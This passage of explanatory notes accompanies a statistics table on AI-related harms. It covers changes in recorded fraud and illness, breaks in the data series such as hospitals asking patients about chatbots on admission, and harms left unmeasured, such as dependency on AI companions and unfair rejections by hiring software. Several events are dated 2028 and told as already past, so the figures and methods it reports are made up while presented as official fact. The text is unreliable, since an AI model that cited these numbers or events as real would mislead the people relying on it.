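Recorded fraud rose by 11% because victims reported a larger share of cases, but the estimated total was 15,000 in both years. Recorded illness and injury rose by 56%, while the estimated total rose by about 17%, well within the margin of error. The table doesn't give an overall total, partly because one person can appear in two rows.

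Known breaks and gaps:

- In April 2028 hospitals began asking patients about chatbots on admission. Wards that tried both forms recorded about 45% more cases with the new one.
- In July 2028 a new code list split "chatbot" into two categories. This does not affect the table.
- One police force sent no fraud data for the last three months of 2028, so the office estimated 60 cases.

Harms not measured:

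- Dependency on AI companions, because clinicians have not agreed where it becomes serious.
- Unfair rejection by hiring or lending software, because applicants rarely know why they were rejected.
- Harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of individual incidents, leaves this out too.
- Near misses and control incidents, which the AI regulator publishes separately.
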